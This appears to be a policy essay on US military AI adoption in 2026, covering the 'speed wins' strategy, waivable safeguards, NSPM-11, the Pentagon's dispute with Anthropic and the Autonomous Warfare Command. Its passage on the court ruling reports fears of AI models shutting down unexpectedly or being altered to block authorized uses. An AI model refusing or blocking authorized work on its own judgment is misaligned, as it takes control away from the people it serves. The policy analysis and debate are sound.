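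Military leaders tend to expect too much of new weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes this to the American military's "can-do" ethos, competition between the services, and program managers who exaggerate to win funding. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun before canceling it in 2021. In 1966 the Army secretary said of a planned missile defense that "all major engineering problems have been solved". The version the Army deployed in 1975 was shut down within months. Such optimism makes a weapon look more decisive and more reliable than it is, and both errors encourage leaders to rush.

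### What a chain of command can do

Hierarchy encourages caution by making particular people responsible for a system and giving them the power to stop its use. After a Patriot battery killed a Navy pilot in 2003, commanders took the whole system out of the war almost at once. Few civilian organizations could withdraw a product from all its users that quickly.

Orders to move quickly also pass down the chain of command. The Air Force and the Space Force have since issued data and AI strategies that build on Hegseth's "Speed Wins" priority, according to the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. An officer in either service who thinks a tool isn't ready must now argue against the defense secretary's stated priority. Some will, but Sagan's work on the nuclear forces suggests that people often keep quiet when reporting bad news could hurt their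 careers.

Hierarchy therefore seems to amplify whatever leaders want, and does not by itself make armed forces cautious. Its effect on safety depends heavily on what leaders order and what they measure.

### The strategy of January 9, 2026

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy as a memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders. Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "therefore speed wins". He also told them that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

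Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behavior matches what people intend, so on a plain reading his words imply that the Pentagon should accept some AI that does not quite do what its users want. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that commanders refuse such systems out of self-interest.

The rule is probably right for many office tools but much less convincing for targeting, and the strategy covers both. Its seven leading projects include the GenAI.mil chatbot service and software agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it).

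Several of the orders turn the general preference for speed into something that officials can enforce:

- Suppliers must be able to get their latest models to troops within 30 days of public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may "waive non-statutory requirements", meaning any rule that Congress has not written into law.
- Officials should eliminate "blockers", a list that includes testing and certification along with contracting, hiring and restrictions on data.
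- Anyone who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official.
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

The Pentagon's AI office must also measure how fast the leading projects deploy, how much people use AI systems, and what effect the systems have on missions. The unclassified text does not require a count of errors, accidents or near misses. On the required measures, a project leader who spends two months fixing a fault will mostly look worse than one who fields a tool quickly.

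There is a respectable case for the strategy. Hegseth wants each leading project to have a single accountable leader and developers to hear from operators within days instead of years. Close contact with operators helped improve Maven's software after its poor start in Somalia. Rivals are also adopting AI, and an army that takes years to approve each update may well lose troops when fighting one that takes weeks.

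The order has not swept every check aside, either, since ChatGPT still had to go through months of security testing before it joined GenAI.mil.

### Which safeguards a secretary can set aside

The board may waive only rules that are not in statute, so the legal basis of each safeguard now matters a great deal. The table sorts the main American safeguards by legal basis.

| Safeguard | Where the rule comes from | What the Pentagon's leaders can do |
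|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major weapons before full production | Statute | They cannot skip it, but can order production after a bad result |
| Mature technology before a major program enters full development | Statute, but only as a factor to consider | Approve the program anyway |
| Limits on attacking civilians | The law of war | They cannot waive it |
| Human control of nuclear launch | A policy statement by Congress, plus Pentagon rules | Change the Pentagon rules, within limits set by the president |
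| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Waive or rewrite it |
| Separate test data and deliberate attacks on AI systems during testing | A Pentagon manual | Waive or rewrite it |
| Approval ranks and civilian-harm thresholds for strikes | Military orders | Change them within hours |

Leaders can change nearly all the safeguards in the table that were written specifically for AI. Congress wrote most of the statutory safeguards with expensive hardware in mind. A statute also protects less than it seems to if the secretary controls the staff who carry it out, as the 2025 cuts to the independent testing office showed.

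It is unclear how far the board's power reaches. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, whereas the strategy sets no such condition for the board. The under secretary who sets up the board is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, so one person would be responsible for both checking weapons and removing barriers to them. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers, and no public list exists. The board may have used its power only on duplicate paperwork, which would do no harm.

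### Speed and control in NSPM-11

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, calls for more safety than Hegseth's strategy does. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. That is a fair description of its emphasis, but the memorandum contains serious requirements for both.

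Agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay" and update their buying procedures within 120 days. They must also ensure that every AI system they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and must plan a test range for national security uses.

The definitions are strict. A system is controllable if people can monitor and correct its operation and results, and robust if it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, the definition of robustness would require a program built to recognize tanks in the desert to work in a snowy town too. Testers could hardly establish such robustness for a new language model within 30 days of its release.

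The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. If an agency needs to keep using such a company, the waiver can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must personally report it to the White House within 30 days. By contrast, a waiver of the senior review under Directive 3000.09 has no expiry date. The government could apply the stricter procedure to weapons without delaying urgent cases, since the report comes after the waiver.

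Speed and control may conflict less than the two documents suggest. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre writes that the January strategy "rightly focuses on speed" but that the work of making AI trustworthy must catch up. Scharre thinks slow procurement, bureaucracy and resistance to change hold back military AI, not ethics policies. If so, the Pentagon could adopt AI considerably faster by fixing its contracts and budgets, while waiving safety tests would help comparatively little. The January list of blockers groups testing with contracting and does not separate their effects.

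### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon already used on classified networks, would not agree. Its terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's objections in a public statement (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that today's best AI is "simply not reliable enough" for them and would put troops and civilians at risk. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. On surveillance, he objected that the law did not yet adequately cover what AI could do with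 data the government can already buy.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the Pentagon rejected a supplier's right to set the limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, defended the same principle in a court brief, which it describes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical tool is an operational risk even if it means no harm.

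According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's account, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some. On March 3, Hegseth formally labeled Claude a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude it from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. The war with Iran had begun three days earlier, and the military was reportedly using Claude in it.

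Courts have split on whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It also found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block uses the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain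 risk*, 2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will.

Both sides relied on the fact that AI is unpredictable. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. At the hearing, two judges treated it as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust Claude, and one called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But every large model is unpredictable, including those of the suppliers the Pentagon kept. The worry that a supplier could change its product during a war is reasonable and more specific. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the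 government's knowledge and approval.

The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not accept a limit its own leaders could not lift, though not that it was about to field autonomous weapons run by Claude. Commanders do want control of their weapons, which is a premise of the argument for caution, but they also want control over anyone who might refuse them. An aircraft maker can tell an air force how fast its jets can safely fly, and a commander can decide to exceed that limit in an emergency. Anthropic wanted a prohibition instead of a warning. Whether that is an improper veto or a sensible refusal to sell an unsafe product depends largely on how far one trusts the Pentagon's own reviews, about which the public has very little evidence.

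### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the adoption of drones and other robotic weapons across all the services. It will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth wants it to "fuse procurement with operations", so that the people who fight with drones work directly with the companies that build them.

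The planners have set a tight schedule. An internal memo of November 30 calls for them to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7 and to have the command partly working by October 1, 2027 (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating a command of this kind requires a law, but the memo says that if Congress does not pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

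A single command could make drones safer by giving one senior officer clear responsibility for them, as the Air Force did for its nuclear forces after the Minot incident. The services are also creating career paths for drone specialists, which could give autonomous weapons the experienced operators that Patriot batteries lacked.

The danger is that one organization will want the weapons, buy them and decide when they are good enough. The Navy combined these jobs in Japan before the 2017 collisions, while its submarine safety program keeps them in separate offices. The mission statement Vincent quotes covers building and sustaining drones in large numbers and fighting cheaply, but does not mention testing or safety. The command does not exist yet, so its designers could still give an independent safety office the power to stop a weapon. Congress could make that a condition of passing the law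 the designers need.

### How China fits the argument

American officials justify much of this speed by pointing to China, whose armed forces speak of the "intelligentization" of warfare. Some Chinese writers have considered the possibility of losing control of such warfare. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, when it discusses a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". An officer who expects this could conclude either that machines need firmer limits or that China must automate before its rivals do.

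Central control could also make a military either more or less cautious about AI. The Chinese military answers to the Communist Party, whose leaders have reason to distrust a weapon that might act without orders or on bad data. That could make them slower than the Americans to let machines decide. But an officer in such a system may find it even harder to report that a favored program is failing, and leaders who never hear about failures will think their AI is more reliable than it is. A few military articles are not enough to establish which effect is stronger, because they do not show how China tests its weapons or which ones it has held back.

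The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence predicted in 2021 that Russia and China were likely to field AI with less rigorous testing than the United States. That may be right, but American leaders who treat the forecast as fact will overestimate what they lose by testing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* recommends that governments avoid talk of an arms race and show rivals that they are spending money on testing. Chinese analysts follow American policy; Fudan University in Shanghai, for example, has published a commentary on NSPM-11. Planners in Beijing who read that "speed wins" have much the same reason to hurry as planners in Washington who read about intelligentization.
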